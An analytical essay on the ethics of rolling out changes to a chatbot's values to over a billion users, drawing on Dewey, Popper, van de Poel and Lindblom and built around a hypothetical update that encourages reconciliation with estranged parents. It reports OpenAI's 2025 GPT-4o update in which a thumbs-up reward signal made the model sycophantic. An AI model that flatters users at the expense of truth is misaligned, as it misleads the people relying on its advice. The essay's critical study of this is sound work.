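# Releasing changes in an AI model's values to a billion people as a moral experiment

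## Values as hypotheses to test, and how an AI model's values reach its users

AI chatbots answer questions about health, money and family as well as questions of fact. They decline some requests, recommend some courses of action and stay neutral about others. The companies behind them change these patterns several times a year. A *value change* is a change in what a deployed AI model treats as good, permitted or advisable. A company can make one by training the model further, rewriting the document that describes how the model should behave, or editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation begins.

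Anyone who changes an AI model's values is betting that its new answers will be better for people than the old ones. Pragmatism, a school of philosophy that began in the United States in the late nineteenth century, includes a theory of how to make such bets. Its leading moral thinker, John Dewey (1859–1952), held that people should treat a judgement about what is good as a scientist treats a hypothesis, by acting on it, looking at what happens, and revising it, a view called *experimentalism*. Dewey's own examples range from a man choosing a suit to a school in Chicago. A change to ChatGPT, the chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, can reach more than a billion people, and it is far from obvious that his advice works at that scale.

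### Dewey's method, step by step

The method starts with habit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, Dewey thought that people mostly act from socially shaped dispositions they are not aware of, and that these serve well enough while the surroundings stay the same. Reflection begins when a habit stops working, perhaps because circumstances have changed and the usual conduct now has disturbing results, or because groups with different customs have come into contact. Dewey called this the problematic situation, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Dewey* stresses that people first encounter it as a practical failure and only then begin to think about it.

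The person then tries to describe the problem and imagines possible solutions. Dewey understood deliberation as a thought experiment in which people rehearse their options and the likely results before committing to one. This produces a value judgement that the Stanford entry summarizes as "try it, you'll like it": if I acted in this way, certain consequences would follow, and I would value them.

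Acting on the judgement provides the data to test it. In one of the entry's examples, a woman gets stomach aches and works out that ice cream causes them. She could give it up, take pills, or switch to a lactose-free kind, and she judges the last of these best. If the substitute tastes awful or the aches continue, she learns that she was wrong and revises her judgement. She may also find that she misdescribed the problem, much as a failed course of therapy can lead a doctor to reconsider the diagnosis. A person may revise her goals too. In another example, a walker on her way to a lake comes to a deep ditch with only a narrow log across it, and may decide that the lake isn't worth the risk.

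Dewey's test is comparative. It asks whether a judgement works better than the alternatives that people have imagined or tried, and Dewey conceded that nobody knows the consequences of trials not performed. It also looks well beyond the person who acts, since the consequences that count are the widest ones, for everyone. Other people's complaints and disapproval are therefore evidence, along with the actor's own regrets, though Dewey didn't take them at face value: some complaints are unreasonable, and some regrets are only the drag of an old habit. (Critics object that consequences cannot decide between people who value the same consequences differently, which is a problem for any attempt to say that a value change was an improvement.)

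### How far Dewey asks for small, local and reversible trials

None of the steps above requires moral trials to be small, local and reversible. Dewey's other commitments support these three conditions to very different degrees.

Locality has the best support. Dewey was a contextualist, meaning that he assessed a value judgement by whether it solved the problem in the situation where the problem arose. He accepted general value judgements because some problems recur in many places, but he treated them as tools and denied that they point to values outside practice. Locality helps the answer fit the problem, because the people who have the problem get to say what it is and are the first to notice when the answer makes things worse. Dewey doubted that anyone in authority could do this for them, since such a person is "likely to be isolated from the real needs of others".

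Dewey's work partly supports reversibility. He wanted people to hold their judgements provisionally, with a view to revising them, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this with the fallibilism of the pragmatists generally, the view that anything we know counts as knowledge only for the time being. But revising a judgement doesn't undo what it caused. If the walker breaks her leg falling off the log, changing her mind about logs won't heal it. Dewey also thought that habits outlive the reasons for them and that willpower alone does not change them, so a value that many people have lived by for a year leaves habits behind when the people who introduced it withdraw it. Reversibility therefore protects the last step of the method, revision, which has little point if it can't change anything.

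Smallness has the least support in Dewey's work. A demand to judge by the widest consequences favors larger trials, because a very small one may never produce those consequences. Dewey founded the Laboratory School at the University of Chicago as a small trial of his theories of education, but he also campaigned for large reforms such as social insurance, a progressive income tax and votes for women. Limiting a trial's size protects people who would otherwise suffer if the hypothesis is false, and it leaves others untouched for comparison, but the explicit argument for reform by limited steps is more Karl Popper's than Dewey's.

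Dewey relied on democracy rather than a limit on the size of trials. According to the Stanford entry, he thought free speech lets officeholders learn what their policies have done, and elections let the public punish those who ignore the results. This is a serious answer to the worry about large trials, at least for governments. It works badly for a chatbot, because users can press a thumbs-down button or leave for a competitor but can't vote on who decides what the model will say next.

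### The reconciliation example

The following chapters use one hypothetical case. A user asks a model, "Should I cut contact with my parent?" The present version lists a complete break, less frequent contact, a frank conversation and counselling as options, and leaves the choice to the user. After an update, the model encourages reconciliation.

Both versions reflect values. The list treats the decision as the user's own and gives no weight to keeping families together, while the encouragement gives that considerable weight. Reasonable people could prefer either. Someone who asks during a quarrel may be grateful a year later for encouragement to reconcile, while someone whose parent was violent may need to hear that leaving is allowed. In Dewey's form, the hypothesis behind the update is that if the model encourages reconciliation, then the people who ask, and others affected by their decisions,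 will value the results more than they would have valued the results of the list.

The example is close to real practice. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 27 October 2025 the company added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its written rules for model behaviour, with examples on emotional closeness, loneliness and relationship advice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* states that the goal is for the model to support and respect users' real-world relationships. A well-meaning person could go one step further, from "support and respect" to "encourage reconciliation", without noticing.

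### What a model's values are, and what sets them

Here, a model's values are patterns that anyone can observe in its answers, whether or not it has inner convictions. The plainest are refusals, as when a model will not help to build a bomb. Others are defaults, which are what the model does when nobody has asked for anything else, and explicit advice on how to live. Tone also counts, because a warm answer and a dry one with the same content can leave a person more or less inclined to act. Even an answer that looks neutral involves a choice. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan, and counts it as a violation if the model first insists on an ethical justification.

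An AI model's values come mostly from its training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. The company starts with a base model that has already learned from a large body of text, then trains it on ideal answers written by people or earlier models. The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written rules, and whether users like it.

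Setting the relative weights of those signals is a value choice. Suppose, with invented figures and only two signals, that the list of options scores 0.9 for completeness and 0.4 for supporting the user's relationships, while the encouraging answer scores 0.7 and 0.8. If completeness gets 80 per cent of the weight, the list wins by 0.80 to 0.72. If the weights are equal, the encouraging answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65, so the advice changes even though nobody wrote anything about parents.

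In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to an update of its model GPT-4o. OpenAI's written rules at the time discouraged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. But the company believes that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together made the model markedly more sycophantic.

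Those written rules are in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document that OpenAI revises every few months and that gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules come first, and no later message can override them. Next come system-level rules, which OpenAI can vary by product or by the user's age, then the instructions of developers who build on the model, then those of users. Guidelines come last, and even hints in the context can override them. If OpenAI had written encouragement of reconciliation as a guideline, a user could override it by typing "just give me the options", whereas a root rule would apply whatever the user typed. The same sentence can therefore make a mild or a severe change to the model's values, depending on its level. OpenAI put its section on real-world ties at the root level.

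A specification affects users only once the model is trained on it or given it in a system prompt. OpenAI says it usually writes the Spec for zero to three months ahead. It also says its models fall short of the Spec because training lags behind the text, sometimes teaches behaviour that contradicts it, never covers every situation, and can generalise in unintended ways. Users may therefore encounter a new value weeks after the company published it, or one the company never published.

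OpenAI argues that even a clever model needs written rules, not just an instruction to be helpful and safe, because "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in matters of ethics. It adds that people need a text they can dispute and amend, and it names revisability as one of the tests of a good Spec. Dewey would have recognised this attitude, though he might have asked more about who does the revising. By the company's account, dozens of employees have contributed text directly, and public feedback is a further input.

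The revisions can be substantial. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party copy of OpenAI's notices, the company reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Someone drafting the answer about the parent could cite human agency to justify the list and care to justify the encouragement.

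The system prompt is the quickest of the three instruments because it is only text and needs no new training. OpenAI used it on 22 January 2026 to make the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Late on a Sunday night in April 2025, the company also used it to reduce GPT-4o's sycophancy before starting the slower process of restoring the old version. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages in ChatGPT to compromise the model's objectivity on purpose. A line such as "where a user is estranged from family, gently encourage repair" might not break that promise, and it would be enough to produce the example.

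### The scale of a release

The figures given here for ChatGPT's weekly users all come from OpenAI, which reported more than 1.2 billion at a press briefing in early December 2026. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report on the figure, also lists the company's earlier ones: 100 million in November 2023, 500 million at the end of March 2025, and over a billion by the end of August 2026. Kantrowitz says in *OpenAI*, an interview with the company's consumer product lead Adam Fry, that the last 200 million arrived within 60 days.

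These figures are also an upper limit on how many people a change reaches, because users do not all get the same model. When OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering in October 2026, the update went to people on the free and cheapest plans and to those who had not signed in, according to Releasebot's copy of the notice. The main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers did not change. A change can still reach its intended users quickly. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 began on a Thursday and finished the next day, at a time when ChatGPT had roughly half a billion weekly users.

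For the reconciliation example, suppose that all 1.2 billion weekly users get the update and that 0.1 per cent of them ask the question about a parent in any given week. That is 1.2 million people a week, or about 170,000 a day. Nobody has measured the 0.1 per cent, but OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier. If the encouragement changes what one asker in fifty does, 24,000 people a week stay in touch with, or go back to, a parent when they otherwise would not have. Some of them mend a family, and others return to someone who hurts them. The company sees very little of either outcome, because both happen after the conversation has ended.

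### What makes a trial unbounded

An *unbounded experiment* is a trial with no limits set in advance on who takes part, how long it runs, or when it must stop. The definition should also cover whether the trial has a comparison, because without one it is hard to tell whether it is time to stop. A trial can have any of these features without the others.

- **Who is exposed.** In the example it is everyone who asks, plus the parents, siblings and children who never typed a word. The group also keeps growing. At the pace of autumn 2026, a change left in place for two months would meet some 200 million newcomers, many of whom had never seen the old behaviour.
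- **For how long.** A clinical trial has an end date. A model's behaviour usually lasts until the company happens to replace it, and the reasons for replacing it may have nothing to do with how the advice turned out.
- **With what comparison.** If every user gets the encouragement at once, no one is left with the list, and the company can only compare this month with last month.
- **Under what stopping rule.** This is a statement, written before the release, of the result that would end it. "We will monitor feedback" is not a stopping rule, because it commits nobody to anything.

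A bounded version of the same update would have limits that the company could write down before the first user saw the new answer. It could give the encouraging answer to a random 1 per cent of askers for four weeks and keep the list for everyone else. That is 12,000 people a week, or about 48,000 in total if nobody asks twice. The company could withdraw the change if reports of threats or violence after renewed contact passed a number set in advance. The trial may well be too small or too short to reveal anything statistically.

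Research ethics, which developed largely around medical trials, commonly uses four principles, and all of them apply to the example. The first is to avoid harm, most obviously to a user who goes back to a violent parent because the model encouraged it. The second is to do good, so the update must have a real prospect of helping families, and one large enough to justify the risk. The third, respect for autonomy, requires that people can decide for themselves whether to take part in a trial. It also applies here because the update tries to influence a decision that belongs to the user. The fourth, justice, concerns who carries the burdens and who gets the benefits. If the encouragement helps the many people who have had an ordinary quarrel but endangers the few who have fled abuse, a good average result would hide the burden on the second group.

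## Deciding whether a release is an experiment

A company could accept all four principles but say that none applies to it, because it is updating a product and not doing research. The distinction matters because a hospital that wanted to compare the same two kinds of advice on its patients would normally have to submit a written plan to an ethics committee first. Since the 1980s, several philosophers and sociologists have argued that the distinction often fails, because putting a new technology into use is itself an experiment on the people who live with it.

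### Society as a laboratory

In their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as a form of social experimentation, since engineers can't know in advance everything a new product will do. They concluded that the people affected should have the chance to give informed consent, as patients in medical trials do.

In *Society as a laboratory*, the German sociologists Krohn and Weyer (1994) explain that society lets scientists make mistakes freely on the understanding that the effects will stay inside the laboratory, be negligible or be reversible. When a company learns how its product behaves by selling it, the mistakes harm other people. Krohn and Weyer call such cases implicit experiments. One example is dioxin, a poison that formed as an unwanted by-product in certain weedkillers. The German manufacturer Boehringer warned other producers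 about it in 1957, but the American company Dow filed the letter and forgot it. The United States then sprayed the weedkillers over Vietnam for a decade, and data collected during the war linked them to birth defects. Dow's opponents in court later complained that it had done no research on long-term exposure, to which Krohn and Weyer answer that "the exposure was the research process".

Krohn and Weyer call a social change an experiment only if it has a hypothesis, a set-up for testing it in which someone varies the conditions and observes the effects, and an organised research process. A release of the reconciliation update to everyone has a hypothesis and perhaps an organised research process, but it lacks controlled variation. They call changes with no organised research behind them "hazardous evolutionary changes".

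### The control dilemma

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) uses a looser definition, under which a technology is experimental if people have too little experience of using it to assess its benefits and risks. Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, was experimental, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. After fifty years of operation, nuclear power is no longer experimental in some respects, but storing its waste for 10,000 years still is.

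The *control dilemma*, which David Collingridge described in 1980, motivates this definition. While a technology is still easy to change, nobody knows what its social effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people and institutions have adapted to the technology and it is hard to change.

The dilemma applies to chatbots too. A company can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, however many people use it, but the effects on people's lives become hard to change. On the invented figures used earlier, the encouragement changes what 24,000 people do each week. If a careful study after a year found that the advice had been bad for a third of the people it affected, the company could delete the line that day, but more than 400,000 people would still be living with what they did because of the advice.

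One response to the dilemma is to predict effects better before release. Van de Poel thinks this is worth doing but limited, because surprises remain and forecasters tend to focus on dramatic possibilities at the expense of likelier ones. His example is the fear that tiny self-copying robots would consume the planet, which drew attention away from more ordinary problems with nanotechnology. The alternative, which he traces to Dewey and Popper among others, is to introduce the technology gradually, watch what happens and correct it along the way. He calls any introduction of a new technology a *de facto* experiment, meaning it is an experiment whether or not anybody planned it, and he sees the task as making that experiment deliberate and responsible.

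### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

Van de Poel listed sixteen conditions to explain what "responsible" requires. He drew them from three codes of research ethics: the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American Common Rule. He noted which of the four principles each article served, then adapted the duties to technology, where it is often unclear who the subjects are and what could happen to them.

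The verdicts below extend Van de Poel's list of conditions to chatbots, which he did not write about. The developer in this case wants to release the reconciliation update to all of its 1.2 billion weekly users. The first seven conditions specify the duty to avoid harm.

1. *Use other reasonable ways of learning first.* The developer can meet this. It can run the new answer on thousands of invented conversations, have family therapists read the results, and interview people who went back to a parent. Van de Poel also counts field tests among these ways, so a small trial should come before a large release.
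2. *Monitor the effects while protecting privacy.* The developer can do this only in part, because to learn what happened in a family after the conversation it would have to question people about one of the most private things they ever typed.
3. *Be able and willing to adapt or stop.* Restoring the old behaviour is technically possible. Willingness is harder to prove, but a developer can meet the condition by writing down in advance what would make it stop.
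4. *Contain risks as far as is reasonable.* The model could ask whether the user feels safe with the parent, and go back to the neutral list if the answer is no or unclear. Some people in danger would still slip through, but the condition requires only reasonable effort, which is within the developer's power.
5. *Scale up deliberately.* A release to everyone at once fails outright. Van de Poel takes this condition from Popper, and its purpose is both to prevent large-scale harm and to improve what people learn.
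6. *Stay flexible and avoid lock-in*, the state in which people no longer consider the alternatives or can't easily switch to them. Keeping the old version in working order, and letting users choose it, would satisfy this.
7. *Do not undermine resilience*, the capacity to cope with surprises. Here resilience comes largely from the siblings, friends and counsellors who might tell the user that the advice is bad. The model can send people to them, but if a billion people get the same default and it is wrong, it is wrong everywhere at once. The developer can meet this one in part.

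The duty to do good leads to two more. The second also covers responsibility, which the medical codes assign to particular people, such as doctors.

8. *Have reason to expect social benefits.* Van de Poel doesn't require anyone to calculate a ratio of benefits to risks, because for a new technology the numbers rarely exist. Decent evidence that many people regret a break they made in anger would be enough, so a developer that has such evidence meets the condition.
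9. *Make clear who is responsible for what*, from setting up the experiment to stopping it. A company can easily do this for its own app by naming the person who watches the results and the person who can withdraw the update.

Respect for autonomy accounts for the next four, and all of them run into trouble over people who never used the product.

10. *Inform the people in the experiment.* A notice in the chat can tell users that the advice has changed and what might go wrong. It will not reach their parents, so the developer meets this in part.
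11. *Get approval from democratically legitimate bodies.* This fails. A parliament could approve the update for its own country, but no elected body speaks for chatbot users everywhere, and a panel that the company picks for itself is not a substitute.
12. *Let those people influence the experiment*, including the decision to stop it. The developer could give a panel of users a real say, which is more than a thumbs-down button offers, but most of those affected would have no part in it. Again the developer gets part of the way.
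13. *Let them withdraw.* A setting that brings back the list of options would be enough for users. A father whose estranged son turns up at the door on a chatbot's encouragement has no such setting, so this too is partial.

The last three conditions concern justice.

14. *Keep vulnerable people out, give them extra protection, or make sure that they particularly benefit.* The developer can exclude children's accounts and anyone who mentions violence. It can't exclude people who have fled abuse and don't say so, and they are the ones most at risk. This is partial at best.
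15. *Distribute hazards and benefits fairly.* A more cautious answer whenever there are signs of danger would narrow the gap between users with an ordinary quarrel and users from dangerous homes, without closing it.
16. *Make harm reversible, or compensate for it.* This fails. Nobody can undo an assault, and the company can't compensate people it doesn't know about for harm that it can't trace to one answer.

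By this count, the developer can meet six conditions, partly meets seven and fails three. It could fix one of the failures, on scaling up, by releasing the update in stages. No rollout plan would fix the other two, because one requires an institution that doesn't exist and the other requires knowledge of people's private lives that the company probably shouldn't have.

Van de Poel treats the conditions as duties that hold unless there are stronger moral reasons on the other side, and he warns against using them as a checklist, so a score of six out of sixteen doesn't pass or fail the update. If a model had started telling people to stop taking their insulin, its developer should correct it for everyone at once, without waiting for a parliament's approval. That reasoning doesn't apply to the reconciliation update, because the list of options may be imperfect, but fixing it isn't an emergency.

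### Why he gives up individual consent

Conditions 10 to 13 replace the informed consent that Martin and Schinzinger wanted. Van de Poel thinks asking each person is impractical, because nobody can identify everyone whom a technology might affect and the information a sensible person would need may not exist yet. He also doubts that individual consent is always desirable, because it would give every affected person a veto, however large the benefits to everyone else. In medicine, the patient usually bears the risk alone, so a refusal affects mainly the patient. The risk of a nuclear meltdown is shared, and one neighbour's refusal would close the power station for the whole region.

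Martin and Schinzinger, who saw part of this difficulty, suggested that a group representing people with similar interests could consent on their behalf once the relevant information had been widely published. Van de Poel asks whether the group would have to be unanimous. If so, a single member could again veto the experiment, and if a majority is enough, the result is hard to call informed consent. He therefore splits consent into separate conditions, requiring that people be informed, that a democratic body approve the experiment, and that those affected be able to influence it and leave it. His conditions on justice are partly meant to stop a majority from sacrificing a few people for the common good.

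Van de Poel's case against individual consent is weaker for a chatbot than for a power station. The company knows which account is asking and can give different people different answers, so one user's refusal would not deprive anyone else of the update. It could let each user choose between a list of options and encouragement to make up. Nobody could tell the user how such encouragement usually turns out, but patients in early drug trials also agree to treatments whose outcome nobody knows. The case is much stronger for parents and siblings, whom the company can't identify and whose risks depend on what the user decides.

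### Whether the word "experiment" adds anything

The philosopher Martin Peterson objected in 2013 that the approach only swaps one question for another. According to *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, Oxford University Press's summary of a chapter in his textbook, it replaces asking whether a technology is ethically acceptable with asking whether it is an ethically acceptable social experiment. Peterson thinks the label adds nothing, because answering the second question requires settling the same moral issues. His *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017) criticises three possible motives for the idea. He would rather judge technologies directly, and according to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he proposes five principles for doing so, concerning costs and benefits, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness.

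Van de Poel replied to the original objection the same year, in *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013), and his later framework gives the fuller defence. Judging whether a technology is acceptable requires predicting its consequences, which people often can't do for a new technology. The conditions for an acceptable experiment mostly concern things people can know and control beforehand, such as how many users get the change and who can stop it.

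The reconciliation update is a good case for him. Nobody today can say whether it's acceptable for a chatbot to encourage reconciliation, because that depends on what happens to the families. We can more easily say that a four-week trial on 1 per cent of askers, with a stopping rule and protection for people in danger, might be acceptable, and that a release to everyone with no end date is not. Peterson could fairly answer that we can ask whether it's acceptable to release the update to 1 per cent of askers for four weeks without using the word "experiment". He is right that the word is dispensable in principle, but I suspect that in practice a product team that thinks it is shipping an update will not ask about size, duration and stopping at all.

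Other critics say that "experiment" is the wrong word. Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, points out that in an ordinary experiment the experimenter stands outside the system, sets the conditions and then leaves the system alone. The people who introduce a new technology are usually part of the system, along with operators, lawmakers and customers with their own plans. The people introducing the technology also tend to redesign it as they go, which Kroes argues makes it unclear what anyone has learned, and about what. He concludes that ethicists should be careful about transferring rules such as informed consent from science to technology.

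Van de Poel concedes that there is often no identifiable experimenter and that people learn by trial and error rather than by testing a scientific hypothesis. But a chatbot company is better placed to run a controlled experiment than those who introduce the technologies in Kroes's examples, such as electricity networks. It can randomly assign users to two versions of the model and keep both unchanged for a month. If it chooses to change the model's tone and memory during that month, Kroes's complaint applies in full.

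Loose use of the word "experiment" can also do harm, as an example in Hansson (2015), *Experiments*, illustrates. Israel raised the speed limit on roads between cities from 90 to 100 kilometres per hour in 1993, and to 110 in 1995. The head of the Road Safety Authority called this an "experiment", but it had no study design, no protocol and no rule for stopping if deaths rose. Doctors demanded the ethical review required for medical experiments, and the authorities ignored them. More people died on the roads. Hansson would reserve the word for controlled interventions. That is a sensible rule about language, but it can't settle who owes what to the public, because a company could then escape an experimenter's duties by leaving out the controls.

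### A test for sorting releases

The term "de facto experiment" avoids that loophole without implying that an uncontrolled release is science. Two questions, asked before a release, distinguish a de facto experiment from a deliberate trial and from routine maintenance.

1. *Is the release a value change, with effects on users that are not already familiar?* The company can check by putting the same few hundred questions about health, money and family to the old and new versions and having people compare the answers. What the company meant to change doesn't matter, since OpenAI never meant to make GPT-4o more sycophantic. If the answer is no, the release is routine maintenance.
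2. *Has the company written down what it expects to happen, who will and won't get the change, what it will measure, and which result will end it?* If so, the release is a deliberate trial. If not, it is a de facto experiment.

Fixing a fault that garbles the list of options is maintenance. Giving the encouraging answer to a random 1 per cent of users who ask, under a written plan, is a deliberate trial, and giving it to everybody with a promise to watch the feedback is a de facto experiment. An instruction to keep answers short can change the advice, even though it looks like maintenance. The shorter answer might leave out counselling and less frequent contact, so that the user is offered only a choice between staying and breaking off.

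Some cases will stay unclear because a release can be more or less experimental. The textbook chapter *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* notes that even a new bridge is experimental to some extent. When the answers differ only slightly, it makes sense to be stricter about questions that many people ask or that lead to decisions they can't take back.

Van de Poel's conditions apply to de facto experiments as much as to deliberate ones, and a written plan doesn't make a trial harmless. McDermott and Hatemi warn in *Ethics in field experimentation* that researchers can now target and affect whole societies, partly because of social media.

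## Choosing the size of the change: piecemeal or holistic

A written plan has to say how large the change will be. Karl Popper (1902–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher of science, gave the best-known argument for keeping it small. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he developed it in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1944) and *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), both written against totalitarianism. In *piecemeal engineering*, reformers take limited steps, check the results and correct their mistakes. In *holistic engineering*, which Popper also called utopian, they remake a whole society at once according to a plan. Popper thought that holistic reformers have little chance of finding out that they are wrong, and his reasons also apply outside dictatorships.

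### Popper's case against changing everything at once

When everything changes at once, nobody can trace an error to its cause. Popper wrote, in a passage quoted in Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy*, that the piecemeal engineer avoids reforms so complex that it is "impossible for him to disentangle causes and effects". Suppose a company changes ten of a model's values on the same day, and reports of harm rise by 5 per cent. Any of the ten changes could be responsible, and so could any of the 45 possible pairs, since two changes that are harmless alone may do damage together. Similarly, several promising changes combined to make GPT-4o more sycophantic. The company can't identify the cause from one figure before the release and one after it, and if it starts patching the model, it adds more changes. Popper called this kind of improvisation "unplanned planning" and expected more of it the larger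 the original plan was.

Large plans also give people reasons to hide failure. Alexander explains in *We can work it out* (2024) that rebuilding a society inconveniences many people for a long time, so the planners need enough power to override complaints. Popper thought that a blueprint for a whole society "demands a strong centralized rule of a few" (quoted in *The Politics of Democracy*, *Partisan Review*, 1951). Such rulers dislike criticism, and without it they don't learn what their policies have done.

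An AI company, by contrast, can't stop journalists and rivals from pointing out its mistakes. But the larger its plan, the more money and careers depend on the plan's success, and much of the evidence of failure is in private conversations that outsiders can't read. Failure can also stay hidden when nobody is lying. Alexander describes how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1957 that sofas kept getting bigger and chandeliers had become heavy enough to fall from the ceiling. Planners judged success by the quantity of raw materials used, so the figures looked excellent. A company that judges an update by the number of thumbs-up ratings could make the same mistake.

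Popper's last reason is that institutions depend on people, who never behave quite as a planner expects. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper believed that holistic planners therefore give up on building a society fit for people and try to "mould" people to fit the society. The plan then can't be tested, because the planners can dismiss anyone who dislikes the result as not yet fully moulded.

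### When a model advises the people who judge it

I think the argument about moulding people is the most serious of Popper's three for a chatbot. He thought moulding people required total power, and a chatbot can't compel anyone, but it does advise the same people whose opinions the company will use to judge the advice.

Suppose that before the reconciliation update, half of users agree that adults should usually try to make up with an estranged parent. After a year of warm encouragement from the model, 65 per cent agree, and users also rate its answers about parents more highly. Perhaps people tried reconciling and found that it improved their lives. Or the encouragement may have persuaded them to accept the standard by which the advice looks good. The ratings would be the same either way. A user with doubts might even ask the model whether its advice had been sound.

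Schools, churches and newspapers also influence the people who judge them, and Dewey expected people to revise their goals as they learned, so a shift in users' values doesn't prove that something has gone wrong. But judging a change becomes difficult when few people remain outside its influence. If only 1 per cent of askers get the encouragement, the rest can judge the results independently, but if everybody gets it, the only independent judges are people who don't use the model, and many of them have relatives who do. A company can reduce this problem by keeping some users on the old version for a long time and by recording facts that don't depend on anybody's approval, such as whether an asker had to leave the parent's home again.

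### Four measures of size

Popper was not clear about what makes a step small. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes him to mean changing one institution at a time. Alexander lists Popper's examples, which include health insurance, unemployment insurance and educational reform. Any of these could affect everyone in a country.

Popper himself admitted that he had put "no limits to the scope of a piecemeal approach" (quoted in Cornelissen 2014, *Politics between philosophy and polemics*). He answered that the real difference is in attitude, because the piecemeal reformer keeps an open mind about how far a reform should go, while the holist has decided in advance that complete reconstruction is possible and necessary. Cornelissen objects that this makes the distinction hard to maintain, because enough successful small reforms could justify a sweeping one. Attitude is also a poor guide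 for outsiders judging a release, since a product team can always claim to have an open mind.

*Re-echoing the Conservatism in Karl Popper's Piecemeal Engineering* (Afisi, 2020) reports that the philosopher Gürol Irzik separated two of Popper's rules, changing as few things as possible and changing each only slightly. Both rules concern the content of a reform. A value change in a chatbot needs two more measures, how many people it will affect and how quickly, because its content is a poor guide to either.

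*Breadth* is how much of the model's value system changes. It makes sense to measure it by counting changed answers rather than changed words, using the same comparison of old and new versions that shows whether a release changes the model's values at all. An instruction to "gently encourage repair" with family is only one line, but it might also change what the model says about former husbands, old friends and business partners.

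*Reach* is the number of people affected, including those who never used the product.

*Speed* is the time between when the first user gets the change and when the last user does. It matters because reports of harm take time to arrive. Suppose again that 1.2 million people ask each week, that nobody asks twice, and that the company needs six weeks to get its first reliable reports of harm. If it releases the change to everyone overnight, 7.2 million people will have had the new answer by then. If it instead raises the share of users steadily from zero to 100 per cent over twelve weeks, 1.8 million will have had it. If it keeps the share at 1 per cent until the reports arrive, 72,000 will.

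*Reversibility* is how far the company can undo the change and its effects on people's lives. It depends partly on how the advice is worded, since someone who has written to a parent can step back much more easily than someone who has moved in with one.

A one-line edit sent to everyone is piecemeal in breadth but holistic in reach. Popper's worry about tangled causes mostly concerns breadth, so it has little force against such an edit. If reports of family trouble rise, the company at least knows which line to suspect. His worry about moulding mostly concerns reach, so it applies to this edit as strongly as it could to any change. A product team that calls its edit "small" may be right about breadth while saying nothing about the other three measures.

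The table compares three cases. The country in the last row is an invented one with 12 million weekly users.

| Case | Breadth | Reach | Speed | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation update for everyone | Small: one kind of advice | Very large: 1.2 million askers a week, plus their families | A day or two | The company can withdraw the text quickly, but not the family decisions |
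| Full rewrite of a specification | Large: potentially all advice | Very large: every user, in many kinds of conversation | Weeks or months, while the company trains models on it | Poor: the company must retrain, and can't tell which rule had which effect |
| Reconciliation update in one country | Small: one kind of advice | Limited: 12,000 askers a week, plus their families | A day or two | As poor for each family, but far fewer families are involved |

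A rewrite can change less than it appears to. When OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, it could in principle have moved old rules under new headings without changing many of the model's answers. Only comparing answers from before and after would show how much they changed. Retraining takes time, which gives people inside and outside the company a chance to object.

The change in one country involves as many askers as a trial on a random 1 per cent of users worldwide. It has the advantage Dewey saw in locality, because the country's counsellors, newspapers and legislators can notice what is happening and argue about it. But the company must compare that country with others, which differ in many ways besides the advice. The choice of country also raises a question of justice, since a company might be tempted to pick one with weak regulators.

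### Lindblom's reasons for small steps

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom defended small steps for a different reason than Popper in his 1959 article *The Science of "Muddling Through"*. Popper's engineer starts with a fairly clear problem and checks whether a reform solved it, whereas Lindblom's public official often can't say what the goal is, because people disagree about values and the official may not know how to rank them in the abstract. So the official compares a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, picks one, watches what happens and tries again. This approach is called *incrementalism*.

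One attraction of piecemeal change is that people can agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. Lindblom treated such agreement as the practical test of a good policy. A family therapist and someone who runs a women's refuge may never agree on how much family unity matters, but they could still agree that a model should ask about safety before it encourages anyone to contact a parent.

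Lindblom knew that officials who consider only a few options will overlook important consequences. He relied on other people to notice those consequences, since most interests in American government have an agency or pressure group to defend them, and one body will take up what another neglects. A company that revises its own model in small steps gets much less of this protection, since people with a stake in the revision, such as the refuge worker, may not even know that it is coming.

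In *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), Lindblom argued that a quick succession of small changes can transform a policy sooner than an occasional large one. A company that edits its model every week could therefore remake the model's values within a year without making a broad change.

### Small steps that add up badly

Econlib cites the American health-care system as an example of this danger. Drawing on the economists Amy Finkelstein and Liran Einav, it describes how one reform after another addressed a particular problem and created new ones for the next reform to fix. The resulting system is too complicated and too fragile, though nobody designed it that way.

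The same could happen to a model. Imagine that a company reviews only edits that make the model more than 2 percentage points likelier to recommend staying in a difficult relationship. Twenty edits of 1 point each would escape review and produce a shift of 20 points. To prevent this, the company should compare each new version with one from a year ago as well as with last week's, and limit the total drift.

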